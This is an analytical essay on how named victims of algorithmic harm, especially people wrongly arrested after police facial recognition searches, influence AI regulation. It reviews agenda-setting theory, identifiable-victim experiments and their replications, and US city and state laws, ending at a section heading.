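# How cases of wrongly harmed individuals shape the regulation of algorithms, and which AI risks they leave out

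## How one person's case can become a rule

Algorithmic harm is the injury or loss that people suffer when software makes or shapes a decision about them. The best-known examples are individual cases: a man arrested by police after a facial recognition search, a family billed by a benefits agency for money they did not owe, a student whose exam grade was lowered by a formula. Lawmakers in several countries have cited such people when writing rules for algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). Other dangers have no identifiable victim, either because each person loses too little to notice or because the event has not happened.

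In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, a 36-year-old father, after using facial recognition to investigate a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. Williams is six feet two and says the man they wanted was five feet six. He spent two days in custody, and his lawyer says prosecutors continued the case even after the defence showed them evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. The case was later dismissed. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, a letter describing the arrest is now part of an official city report. Everyone else whose photograph the police can search runs some small chance of the same mistake, but they have no wrongful arrest to report.

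Williams is an identified victim, meaning a particular person, known by name or face, who has suffered harm. A statistical victim is someone who suffers or will suffer harm but whom others know only as part of a number or a probability. An example is any one of the 50,000 people a year who were dying on American roads in 1966, according to *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023). People tend to care more about identified victims than statistical ones, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. Diffuse harm is harm spread over many people, each of whom loses little or cannot tell that they were harmed. In 2016, for instance, Canadian immigration officials used facial recognition on travellers at Toronto's main airport without their consent, and a scanned passenger would have had little reason to suspect it. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that at once kills or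 injures many people or does very large damage, such as someone making and releasing a dangerous virus with an AI system's help.

### Kingdon's streams and Birkland's focusing events

John Kingdon's 1984 book on agenda-setting gave political scientists a standard account of how a problem reaches the people who make rules. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises this account, in which three streams of activity run side by side. The problem stream holds all the conditions competing for officials' attention, which officials notice through statistics, feedback on existing programmes or crises. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, often long before anyone in power wants one. The politics stream consists of the party balance, interest groups and what elected officials believe the national mood to be.

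Policy changes when the three streams meet. Kingdon used the term "policy window" for the brief period when this can happen, and "policy entrepreneurs" for the people who use it to join a problem to the solution they already favour. Windows close quickly, so the solution usually has to be ready before the crisis. An advocacy group that starts drafting a bill on the day an arrest makes the news will probably finish after the coverage has faded.

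A bill can also reach the agenda without becoming law. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a later version of the theory with two windows. In the agenda window, a problem is paired with a proposal. In the decision window, the proposal has to get past vetoes and party discipline and win enough votes. A sympathetic victim may greatly help a bill reach the agenda but do very little to help it pass.

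In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge the criticism that researchers who use the theory do not define or measure its main terms consistently. The theory is better for organizing an account of how a policy changed than for showing which factor caused the change.

Kingdon used "focusing event" for a crisis that draws public and official attention to a problem, and he stretched the term to cover disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's own experience. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, argues that this was too broad (Birkland, 2018). In 1997 he had proposed a tighter definition, in which the event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible to a definable place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same moment. He called these "potential"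 focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will have any effect.

Many events draw a burst of attention and have no further effect. DeLeo and colleagues list what helps an event change policy: suddenness, which lets officials treat it as bad luck rather than their own failure; severity; the way people frame the cause; and the agencies and laws already in place. In Signé's reading of Birkland, it also matters whether organised groups are ready to act. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings draw just as much attention but seldom lead to new policy, because rival camps fill the debate with their own versions of the problem. A single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change, though a run of similar events is more likely to.

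A wrongful arrest only partly fits Birkland's definition. It is sudden for the person arrested, but it injures one person, and the public may not hear of it until months later. Much of its influence comes from the suspicion that it is one of a series. In June 2026, CBS News reported in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* that the arrest was one of more than a dozen linked to the technology in recent years. Once the arrests are counted together, they draw attention partly as a statistic, which is the slower route in Kingdon's problem stream.

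Harms that build up gradually fit the idea of a focusing event even less well. DeLeo and colleagues tested the idea on COVID-19, which experts had foreseen and which spread over months. They found that the pandemic had a large effect on what Congress and the press discussed, but that it did not meet the definition of a focusing event and that, by early 2021, policymakers had learned little from it that they could apply to the next disease. A diffuse algorithmic harm has the same slow onset without the death toll, and there may never be a single day when everyone discovers it.

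Events in general may also be attracting less attention than they used to. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, whose abstract appeared in May 2026, compares Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic, and shows a significant fall in interest in the two later groups. The sample is small, and searches for hurricanes are weak evidence about votes on regulating algorithms.

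### From harm to rule

A case can stall at several points before it becomes a rule. Someone has to discover the harm and learn that software played a part in it. A job applicant rejected by a scoring program usually sees only the rejection. Then a lawyer or journalist has to present the case as a public problem. Scholars call this person a problem broker, as distinct from a policy entrepreneur, who brings a solution. Legislators then need a ready proposal and the votes to pass it, and an agency needs the staff and records to enforce the law.

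Williams had the help of the Legal Aid Society, a New York organisation that defends people in criminal cases and says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years. It wrote a letter about him in August 2025. On 17 November 2026 the city's inspector general for the police published a report that includes his case. The report found that the police largely complied with the POST Act, a city law that requires them to publish their policies on surveillance technology, but that their policies and procedures for facial recognition had weaknesses. The police said they were reviewing the report. The case reached this official record nineteen months after the arrest, through a review of a law that the city had passed five years before the arrest.

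DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster does not show that anyone learned from the disaster, since many such laws just send more money to existing programmes.

### What researchers have found about AI

If individual cases drove AI policy directly, they should appear in the documents where governments explain their plans. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, looked for them in 63 strategy documents that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020 and later collected on its AI website. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the events, problems and solutions they mention. Schiff sorted the events into "traditional" ones, which included technical advances, military rivalry and the adoption of AI by industry, and "transformative" ones, which were protests, scandals and disasters.

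Of the 63 documents, 40 mention at least one traditional event and 10 mention at least one scandal, disaster or protest. Nearly 96% of the events mentioned are traditional. Wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition and crashes of self-driving cars hardly appear, even though 57 of the documents discuss ethics at some point.

Schiff may have missed some victims' stories, because the documents come mainly from the executive branch and the study did not cover legislative hearings or lobbying, where such stories are most likely to appear. Schiff acknowledges that scandals may have influenced legislators or the public without appearing in agency reports. Only one person coded the documents, using a looser definition of an event than Birkland's. This probably inflates the traditional share, but it does not explain why only ten documents mention a scandal, disaster or protest. A later study by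 Schiff, which Signé summarises, found that public attention to AI on social media led attention in Congress to the economic side of AI, but not to its ethics.

Stix and Maas (2021) take the opposite view in *Bridging the Gap*, writing that high-profile incidents "have driven policy shifts" on AI. Their three examples are the pushback against an algorithm in the United Kingdom's visa system, a law regulating AI in job interviews (the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act), and a California law that requires bots to identify themselves. They make the claim in one sentence of a paper about something else and do not trace how an incident led to any of the three. Their claim and Schiff's result can both be true. Two of the examples are state laws and the third is British, so none would have appeared in a set of federal strategy papers.

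Lupo makes the fullest argument that incidents lead to regulation, drawing mostly on older technologies. Road deaths in the United States helped shift the duty of safety from drivers towards manufacturers, who had to fit seat belts and airbags. The International Civil Aviation Organization set English-language standards for pilots and controllers after an analysis of seven accidents that had killed 1,460 people. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the British government moved responsibility for offshore safety away from the department that also promoted oil production. Lupo explains that weak points in complex machines stay hidden until something goes wrong, so regulators learn things from each accident that they could not have known earlier.

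For AI, Lupo calls the same link only "plausible", and some of the article's own figures count against it. AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents, held 871 cases, and only 11 came from the justice sector. Yet the European Commission listed several kinds of court software as high-risk in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Self-driving vehicles were among the most common sources of incidents in another database but were not listed, though the EU regulates vehicle safety under separate laws. Lupo says the article cannot assess how far incidents in government shaped the Commission's strategy.

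The comparison with aviation has another problem. Air accident investigators examine the wreckage to work out what failed, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases have no investigators and depend mainly on press reports. Their records therefore contain less of the technical information that Lupo's explanation relies on, and more of the personal stories that journalists look for. Lupo's precedents also involved many deaths, whereas Williams lost two days and his peace of mind.

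### Duties before harm and remedies after it

Piper Alpha led to a rule requiring a safety case for every offshore installation, even one that had never had an accident. A safety case is a document based on an analysis of the installation's risks. This requirement is an advance duty, which is a legal duty that applies before any harm has occurred. In AI law, advance duties include testing a system, publishing a safety plan, or writing an impact assessment, which is a study made before a system goes into use of whom it could harm and how. An after-the-fact remedy is compensation, a court order or a rule change that follows proven harm.

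Legal remedies work best for identified victims. Williams can say what happened to him, when, and who did it. A person who has lost a few dollars to a biased price, or who does not know that a program ranked them lower, has little to bring to court. After a catastrophe, a remedy comes too late for the dead, and the damages could exceed what the responsible company could pay. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that AI strains the traditional model of liability, so it is unsurprising that lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have turned to risk regulation.

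Harm to named victims can lead to advance duties as well as remedies. The safety case was an advance duty that resulted from 167 deaths. A single arrest can likewise lead to a rule that protects people whom the police have not yet searched for.

### Four tests of cause

Because a case and a rule can appear together without one causing the other, it helps to put the same questions to each pair.

1. Did the case come before the rule?
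2. Did lawmakers cite it?
3. Does the content of the rule match the harm?
4. Did places without such a case act anyway?

Dates can rule out a case as the cause of a rule. New York passed the POST Act in 2020, so Williams's arrest had nothing to do with its passage, though people often mention the two together. The date of the first draft matters most, because policy entrepreneurs keep bills ready until there is a chance to pass them. A legislator can name a victim in support of a text that someone else wrote years earlier, so the citation does not prove that the case led to the rule. A close match between the harm and the rule is stronger evidence. In a false match, facial recognition links an image to the wrong person. A law that forbids police to arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone addresses that harm directly, while a law that only makes police publish a policy addresses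 a more general worry about secrecy.

COMPAS, a program that some US jurisdictions use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows how the answers can differ. Critics accused it of associating membership of an ethnic minority with a high risk of reoffending, and the press covered the dispute widely. The Commission's proposal then listed criminal risk assessment as high-risk, which closely matches the complaint. The evidence from citation is weaker, as Lupo says only that the case "may be part of the motivations". The controversy came from American courts, but a case can also influence regulation elsewhere. DeLeo and colleagues note that the experience of nearby jurisdictions can influence policy, and a scandal in the press can reach much further. Regulation in a place with no local victim is therefore evidence against a case's influence only if the legislators had not read about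 cases elsewhere.

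## What experiments show about named victims

In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling asked readers to imagine a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. He expected the post office to be "swamped with nickels and dimes" for her. But he thought few people would shed a tear or write a cheque if they heard that, without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts would deteriorate and slightly more patients would die.

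Schelling did not think this preference irrational. A column quoted by Econlib explains his reasoning. Communities often spend millions of dollars to rescue a trapped miner but refuse to spend $200,000 on a guardrail that would save one life a year on average, because abandoning a known person in distress is quite different from running a small risk of dying on the road. If Schelling is right, a legislature that acts for one wrongly arrested man and ignores an error rate has not necessarily made a mistake.

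### Picking the victim first

The girl and the hospital patients differ in several ways, and Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) pointed out that any one of these differences could explain why people treat such victims differently. They tested four of them. First, an identified victim is more vivid. Second, the harm to an identified victim is certain, while a statistical victim faces only a probability of harm. Third, people judge an identified victim's case after the event, when it is easier to assign blame. Fourth, an identified victim is the whole of the group at risk, while a statistical victim is one among perhaps millions. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) summarises the results as strong support only for the size of the group, and little for vividness.

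Small and Loewenstein doubted that group size was the whole explanation. They wanted to identify a victim without revealing anything about them, because even a first name might make a stranger more likeable. In a laboratory game at Carnegie Mellon University, 76 students each received $10 in tokens, and half then lost the money by drawing a card. Students who kept their money could share it with someone who had lost theirs. In one version the giver drew the loser's number before deciding how much to share, and in the other just afterwards. Givers learned nothing about the loser from the number, and everyone stayed anonymous.

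Students who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, while those who had not gave $2.12. About 46% of those who had drawn gave at least half of their money, compared with 19% of those who had not. The share who gave nothing was nearly the same in both groups, so the draw seems to have made givers more generous without leading many more students to give.

A second experiment used a real charity. The researchers paid 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh $5 each for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses for needy families. The letter described four families without naming them. Some people read that the charity had already chosen which family would get the house, and others read that it would choose later. Neither group was told which family it was. The first group gave an average of $2.93, and the second gave $2.33.

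Both samples are small, and the charity result only just reaches statistical significance (p = .05). In the laboratory, Small and Loewenstein also assigned students to versions by whole session, so there were fewer than 76 independent observations. The design is still the cleanest test of identification alone, and it resembles the choice between remedying a harm and imposing a duty to prevent one. A man the police have already arrested is a specific victim even before a newspaper names him, but nobody can yet identify the people an impact assessment would protect.

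### One child, eight children and a page of figures

In 2005, Kogut and Ritov tested whether people respond as strongly to a group of identified victims as to a single one. *Compassion Fade* (2014) reports that they asked people to contribute to a life-saving treatment for either one sick child or eight, with the same target sum in both cases. Some participants also saw the children's names and pictures. These participants felt more distress and gave more when shown one child than when shown eight.

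In *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested how much people donate when they see a story and statistics together. They paid 159 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each and invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. One group read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and gave $2.38 on average. Another group read figures on food shortages affecting millions of people in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia, and gave $1.14. A third group read both Rokia's story and the figures, and gave $1.43, much closer to the average for the statistics alone.

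In another of their experiments, with 121 people, half first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The lesson cut gifts to Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36 but left gifts to the statistical victims almost unchanged, at $1.26 with the lesson and $1.17 without it. Small and colleagues conclude that deliberate thought reduces sympathy for an individual victim without increasing sympathy for statistical victims. If that holds outside charity, campaigners may weaken legislators' sympathy for a victim when they follow that person's story with the number of people affected, as they usually do.

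However, Rokia's story differs from the statistics in more than identifying a victim. It comes with a photograph and a promise that the money will go to her, while the statistics describe droughts and displaced populations in other countries. Small and colleagues acknowledge that donors may have felt that $5 could change one girl's life but would make no difference to a famine.

They also do not recommend giving up the poster child. They argue that some donors might give nothing without a victim to care about, so money given to a named child is not always lost to other children. The same may be true of lawmaking, since a committee might otherwise have spent the hours it gives to a wrongful arrest on a subject unrelated to algorithms.

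### What larger studies found

Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments in a 2016 meta-analysis. They found an average correlation of .05 between identifying the victim and helping. The effect appeared mainly under narrow conditions, such as when a request for money included a photograph of a single poor child who bore little responsibility for being in need.

A correlation of .05 is very small. It means that identification accounts for a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how much people help. If one person who read about an identified victim and one who read about a statistical victim were picked at random, the first would be the more generous about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if identification made no difference. With two groups of equal size, the correlation corresponds to a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual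 answers vary. In the Habitat for Humanity experiment, that gap would have been about 23 cents, while Small and Loewenstein found 60. Even 23 cents a letter might matter to a charity that sends out a million letters.

Even the average correlation of .05 may be too high. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) notes that the three largest studies in the meta-analysis found almost no effect; one, with 12,802 participants, had a correlation of .004. Journals tend to publish positive results more readily than null ones, which inflates the average. When Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same data and corrected for this, the correlation fell to .002.

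Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, also repeated the 2007 research on Rokia and found no effect. They estimated that the type of victim explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, with a 95% confidence interval reaching only 0.3%, according to the entry on *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's public catalogue of replications. In the original experiment with Rokia and the famine figures, the share was 7%.

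Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with 1,835 American online workers, more than ten times the original number of participants. Participants imagined having $5 and said how much of it they would give to one sick child or to eight, with or without names and pictures. Neither identification nor the number of children made a detectable difference. The replication was limited because the donations were hypothetical and many people chose the full $5, which left little room for a more moving appeal to raise the total. Its participants also differed from the original ones, who were Israeli students.

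Feldman is an author of both replications, but other groups have reached similar results. In a peer review that lists the mixed evidence, Feldman cites three studies by Moche and Västfjäll, with 1,508 people in different countries, in which identifying the victim had no overall effect on any measure. *The elusive power of the individual victim* is more relevant to regulation because its two experiments measured support for policies as well as donations and volunteering. Appeals about one victim did no better than appeals about many.

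*Helping one or helping many?* pooled 41 studies with 13,259 participants and found that people tended to help less as the group of victims grew. This finding concerns the number of victims more than whether they can be identified. Majumder and colleagues found no identified victim effect, but eight children still attracted no more money than one. A harm that affects a million people could therefore receive too little attention because people do not scale their concern to the numbers, even if no individual case draws attention away.

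Naming a victim can also reduce sympathy. American participants offered less to identified Russian children than to children they knew nothing about. Campaigners who identify a victim also reveal the person's nationality, age and perhaps criminal record, and some of the audience may care less as a result.

### Stories about AI risk

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward that applied the idea to AI. The researchers wrote short stories about risks that included biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, using ChatGPT for first drafts. They wrote two versions for each risk, one about an individual victim and one that gave the scale of the problem in statistics. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about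 AI risks before and after.

Every story raised concern, and the stories about individuals raised it slightly more. The total effect of victim type was b = -.06 (p = .016). The sign is negative because the researchers coded individual victims as 1 and statistical victims as 2, so people who read the statistics ended up 0.06 points less concerned. The post does not give the length of the rating scale, but 0.06 points would be 1.5% of the range on a five-point scale and 1% on a seven-point scale. A gap of this size would appear if about one reader in seventeen answered one point higher and everyone else answered as before. The p-value means that a gap this large would be unusual if the two versions worked equally well, but it does not measure whether the gap is big enough to matter.

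Ward's team then asked why the individual stories did better. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third factor. Vividness accounted for .04 of the .06 effect, and the rest was too small to distinguish from zero. A sense of control over the risk explained almost none of the effect.

According to the text of the post, participants found the stories about individuals more vivid, while one figure caption has them as less vivid. The statistics agree with the text. If the caption were right, the statistics would imply that vivid stories lower concern, which is the opposite of the team's conclusion. The caption's labels are probably reversed.

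The evidence that vividness is the mechanism is weaker than the phrase "fully mediated", used by Ward's team, suggests. The team assigned the stories at random but could not assign how vivid each reader would find them, and readers who were already worried may have rated a story as more vivid for that reason. Donation experiments also show that strong feelings need not lead to action. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* includes a study that added mental imagery exercises to make a child's case more affecting. Identifying the child changed people's emotions but not their willingness to donate.

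The most compelling of Ward's stories was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Unlike the others, which came from news reports, it was an invented story set in the future. A catastrophic risk can therefore have an identified victim, at least in fiction, before anyone has died. The result does not show how much of the story's force came from the victim, since a nerve agent is also more frightening than a deepfake. A commenter on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* doubted that the method would work for the risk of human extinction, where very specific scenarios seem to backfire. (Frightening scenarios may at least do little harm to other causes: an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, which the University of Zurich reports, found that apocalyptic warnings did not make people forget AI's present dangers.)

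### From donors to legislators

Ward's participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the team acknowledges that these participants may not resemble the people who make decisions about AI. The donors in Pittsburgh were deciding what to do with $5, whereas a legislator deciding whether to support a bill has months to think and must consider party leaders, lobbyists and a budget. If Small and colleagues are right that deliberation weakens sympathy for an individual, the effect should fade during such a process.

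The effect on ordinary readers could reach lawmakers through public opinion, and Ward's team says it has anecdotal evidence of this. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a test of messages about AI risk, cites research showing that elites and institutions determine policy more than voters do when an issue is not prominent with the public. A shift of 0.06 points in average concern would probably not make an issue prominent, so small effects on individuals are not evidence of large effects on law.

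The experiments also don't rule out large effects in particular cases. Experimenters show strangers a randomly chosen version of a story once, whereas an advocacy group can search for the most sympathetic victim and bring that person to a hearing before a committee chair who already wants a bill. The chair may feel no more sympathy than the average donor and still choose the victim's story because reporters will cover it.

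## Wrongful arrests and police facial recognition in the United States

When American police have a picture of a suspect but no name, they can search for the face with facial recognition software. The picture, called a probe image, is usually a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a string of numbers called a faceprint and compares it with the faceprints in a database of driver's licences, mugshots or photographs copied from websites. It returns a list of possible matches, ranked by similarity. A detective or analyst chooses someone from the list, and police often then show that person's photograph to a witness.

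The software searches for faces that resemble the suspect's, and a large database will nearly always contain some. If a program wrongly accepts one comparison in a million, a search of ten million strangers' photographs would produce about ten false matches, whether or not the culprit was also in the database. Clearview AI, which sells searches to police, says it holds more than 50 billion images, according to the Royal Examiner's *Facial Recognition in Policing is Getting State-by-State Guardrails*.

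A witness's identification is not an independent check on a facial recognition search if the search chose the face the witness is shown. In a lineup of six photographs, a witness who guesses will pick an innocent suspect one time in six, provided the suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other five people do. Facial recognition removes that safeguard because it selects the suspect for looking like the culprit. In a brief for a Detroit case, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) argued that an identification based only on such a search is "inherently suggestive".

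### How the checks failed in Robert Williams's case

On 2 October 2018 someone stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police arrested Robert Williams for the theft fifteen months later, on his front lawn and in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. At the time of the theft, he had been driving home from work outside the city. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), from his lawsuit against the city, follows the investigation step by step. It gives only his side, and the case settled without a trial. However, the police chief at the time of the arrest had already called the detective's work "clearly sloppy".

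The probe image was poor. The thief spent two minutes in the shop, mostly with his back to the cameras, and wore a baseball cap that shaded his face. In March 2019 a detective picked a dark, blurry still from the footage. Detroit police then had no policy on which images were good enough to search.

The Michigan State Police ran the search, which matched an expired driver's licence photograph of Williams but not the newer one the state also held. This should have made the detectives doubt the result. A research scientist later testified that Williams was only the ninth-best match, so a person rather than the software had apparently singled him out. The report sent to Detroit left out the confidence score and the other candidates, and the detectives asked for neither. It did carry a warning, in capital letters, that the match was not a positive identification and did not amount to probable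 cause, the level of evidence police need for an arrest.

A salesperson had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the detective then in charge could not get the shop's staff to view a lineup. He turned instead to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video. Another detective told her that facial recognition had already found a match. She compared six photographs with a still she had brought and picked Williams while the detective in charge stood a few feet away.

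That same day the detective requested an arrest warrant. He called the search result a "hit" and did not mention that the contractor was not an eyewitness. The sergeant who approved the request worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience. Neither the prosecutor nor the magistrate received the video, and nobody checked where Williams had been on the day of the theft.

### Cities that acted before the first known victim

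On 14 May 2019 San Francisco's supervisors voted to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, had wrongly arrested Nijeer Parks after a false match that February, but the public did not yet know about it. Williams's case was the first to become public, more than a year after the vote, so no named victim of a wrongful arrest can have caused the ban.

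Campaigners had test results instead. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how accurately three companies' programs classified faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These figures gave campaigners a simple measure of racial bias, but they are not error rates for police searches, because classifying a face as male or female is a different task from finding whose face it is.

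In 2018, the ACLU ran a test closer to police work. It used Amazon's software to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and 28 members were wrongly matched. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low for police work. The test illustrated the risk with identifiable people, although none of the 28 had been arrested because of a false match.

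The ACLU also had a bill ready, a model ordinance it had promoted since 2016 that requires police to get elected officials' approval before using surveillance equipment. San Francisco's law followed this model and added the ban on facial recognition. The supervisors wrote into the law that facial recognition would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of continuous government monitoring. The second harm can occur even when every match is correct.

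It is less clear whether Williams's arrest influenced Boston's ban, because the council voted on 24 June 2020, the day newspapers first reported the arrest. The news may have helped the ordinance pass, but it doesn't explain why the ordinance was proposed, since the text was already before the council. According to the ACLU's complaint, Ricardo Arroyo, the councillor who sponsored it, said that the technology had "an obvious racial bias" and a chilling effect on civil liberties. The city's police commissioner did not oppose the ban. The vote also came a month after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, when protests had put racism in policing at the top of the news, so it is hard to attribute much of what legislators did about facial recognition in the rest of 2020 to one arrest.

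Detroit's police had also written rules on facial recognition before any victim was known. The department adopted its first policies in April 2019, and in September it prohibited the tool's use in cases of non-violent theft. Officers arrested Williams for a non-violent theft more than three months later. The search in his case predated both policies, and the department never required detectives to apply the new rules to searches they had already run.

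### Bans that did not last

New Orleans banned police facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022. Virginia passed a law in 2021 that barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's permission, then replaced that law in 2022 with one that let police use the technology under conditions. Killings had meanwhile risen sharply across the country, and supporters of both 2022 changes argued that police needed facial recognition to solve violent crimes.

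At the time of these reversals, in mid-2022, neither New Orleans nor Virginia had a publicly known wrongful arrest of its own from facial recognition. The closest case was that of Randal Quran Reid, whom Georgia police arrested on a warrant from Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans. His arrest came in November 2022, four months after New Orleans had lifted its ban. Both places had banned the tool because of a risk rather than a known local case, and a rise in killings was enough to outweigh that risk. It is impossible to say whether a local victim would have saved either ban.

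Virginia's new law addresses the risk of misidentification by requiring accuracy testing and forbidding police to arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone. California banned the use of facial recognition with police body cameras, but the ban expired in January 2023, and legislators had not replaced it two years later.

Supporters of police facial recognition can also point to a named victim. Blake Story was shot dead in Cleveland, and police used Clearview's software to link the killing to a man they could not otherwise identify. A judge threw out key evidence because the prosecution had improperly relied on the match. Prosecutors said they could not win a conviction without that evidence, as The Record's *Prosecutors say they can’t obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence* reports. Story's case may go unsolved because a court restricted the software's use.

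### What Detroit agreed to

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, paying him $300,000 and accepting new rules for its police. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)*, detectives now need independent and reliable evidence connecting a suspect to the crime before they can follow a facial recognition match with a lineup. To seek an arrest warrant, they must document evidence beyond the match and the lineup, and two supervisors must approve the request.

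Several terms answer particular mistakes in Williams's case:

- Investigators must record the quality of the probe image.
- They must record how many other photographs of the suspect were in the database but did not come up in the search, as happened with Williams's current licence.
- Nobody may tell a witness that facial recognition has produced a lead.
- Witnesses must see the photographs one at a time and state how confident they are.
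- If anyone is charged, prosecutors must receive the records of the search.

Another term forbids police to put the matched photograph in a lineup. This would not have helped Williams, because the detective used a current picture of him instead of the expired one that had been matched, and the contractor still chose him. The requirement to find other evidence first matters more, because it applies however police arrange the lineup.

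Williams's case produced Detroit's rule by any of the tests of cause. The harm came first, the rule came out of his lawsuit, and its contents closely match the harm. But Detroit had at least two other known wrongful arrests, those of Michael Oliver in 2019 and Porcha Woodruff in 2023, and the Insurance Journal (2025) attributes the city's changes to Woodruff's arrest and one other case.

Woodruff's arrest also shows why the settlement did more than promise change. After Williams's story became public, the police chief said the department had changed its policy so that such an arrest would never happen again. But in February 2023, officers arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. The settlement requires the department to audit all cases since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can also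 enforce the settlement for four years, whereas nobody outside the department could enforce its earlier policies in the same way.

### State laws and what they would have prevented

Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counted 15 states with limits on police use of facial recognition at the end of 2024. Indiana has since passed a rule similar to Detroit's, which would bring the total to 16 if every earlier law is still in force. Other counts differ because they cover different kinds of laws. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counts 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws specifically about facial recognition. Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025) counts 23 states with laws on how companies collect faces and other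 biometric data, but these laws do not generally regulate what police do with a match.

Named victims probably helped some of these laws pass. Wrongful arrest cases appear in proposed legislation, according to the Royal Examiner. By 2019 five states had acted, all of them only on body cameras, and most of the stronger laws came after Williams's arrest became public, so the cases could have had some influence. The contents of the laws are weaker evidence, since most of their provisions would not have prevented what happened to him. The table compares each type of rule with the facts of Williams's case. The types and the number of states come from Laperruque, who counts some states under more than one type.

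| Rule | States at the end of 2024 | Would it have stopped Robert Williams's arrest? |
|---|---|---|
| A match cannot be the sole basis for an arrest | 7 | Probably not, because police also had the contractor's choice from the lineup |
| Police may use the tool only for serious crimes | 6 | Only if the state's list left out shoplifting |
| Defendants must learn that police used the tool | 5 | No, because notice comes after the arrest |
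| Police need a warrant, a court order or probable cause to search | 4 | Probably not, because the video showed a theft |
| Police may not use the tool with body cameras | 3 | No, because the video came from a shop |
| The software must meet testing and accuracy standards | 2 | Unclear, because tests often use much better images |

The "sole basis" rule is the most common and seems to answer Williams's complaint directly, but Laperruque points out that a match can still be the main reason for an arrest and can bias the evidence that police collect afterwards. To satisfy the rule, detectives need only one more piece of evidence, which a witness who has just seen a look-alike can easily supply.

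Maryland is one of the seven states with this rule. Before legislators passed the law in 2024, ACLU of Maryland lawyers told them it should specify what further investigation police must do after a match, but it does not. In April 2026 the organisation published the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother whom Maryland police had accused of bank fraud. Guards at a military base discovered the warrants in June 2021, when her daughter was delivering food there. Williams then spent six months in jail, although she had never been to Maryland.

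Police held no lineup in her case. A bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list for police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a facial recognition search and replied with her name. A Maryland detective compared her photograph with the suspect's, thought the two looked alike, and told the court he had confirmed the identification. She was innocent, but the software had selected her because she looked like the suspect. Her arrest predates Maryland's law, so it does not show that the law failed, but it does show what a detective could still offer as a second piece of evidence under a sole-basis rule.

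In November 2026, a New Jersey committee advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. This was more than seven years after police in the state arrested Parks, whose case may or may not have contributed to the bill. The sponsors wanted to understand how police use the technology before deciding on restrictions, according to Janoski (2026), in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*.

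### Fargo, Florence and the courts

In July 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained after a false match. She spent more than five months in jail. Fargo's police adopted a new facial recognition policy in March 2026, after her case became public, and the city now faces a lawsuit over the arrest. The timing is consistent with a local rule made in response to a named victim, as in Detroit, though Fargo acted within months of her release and Detroit's settlement took four years.

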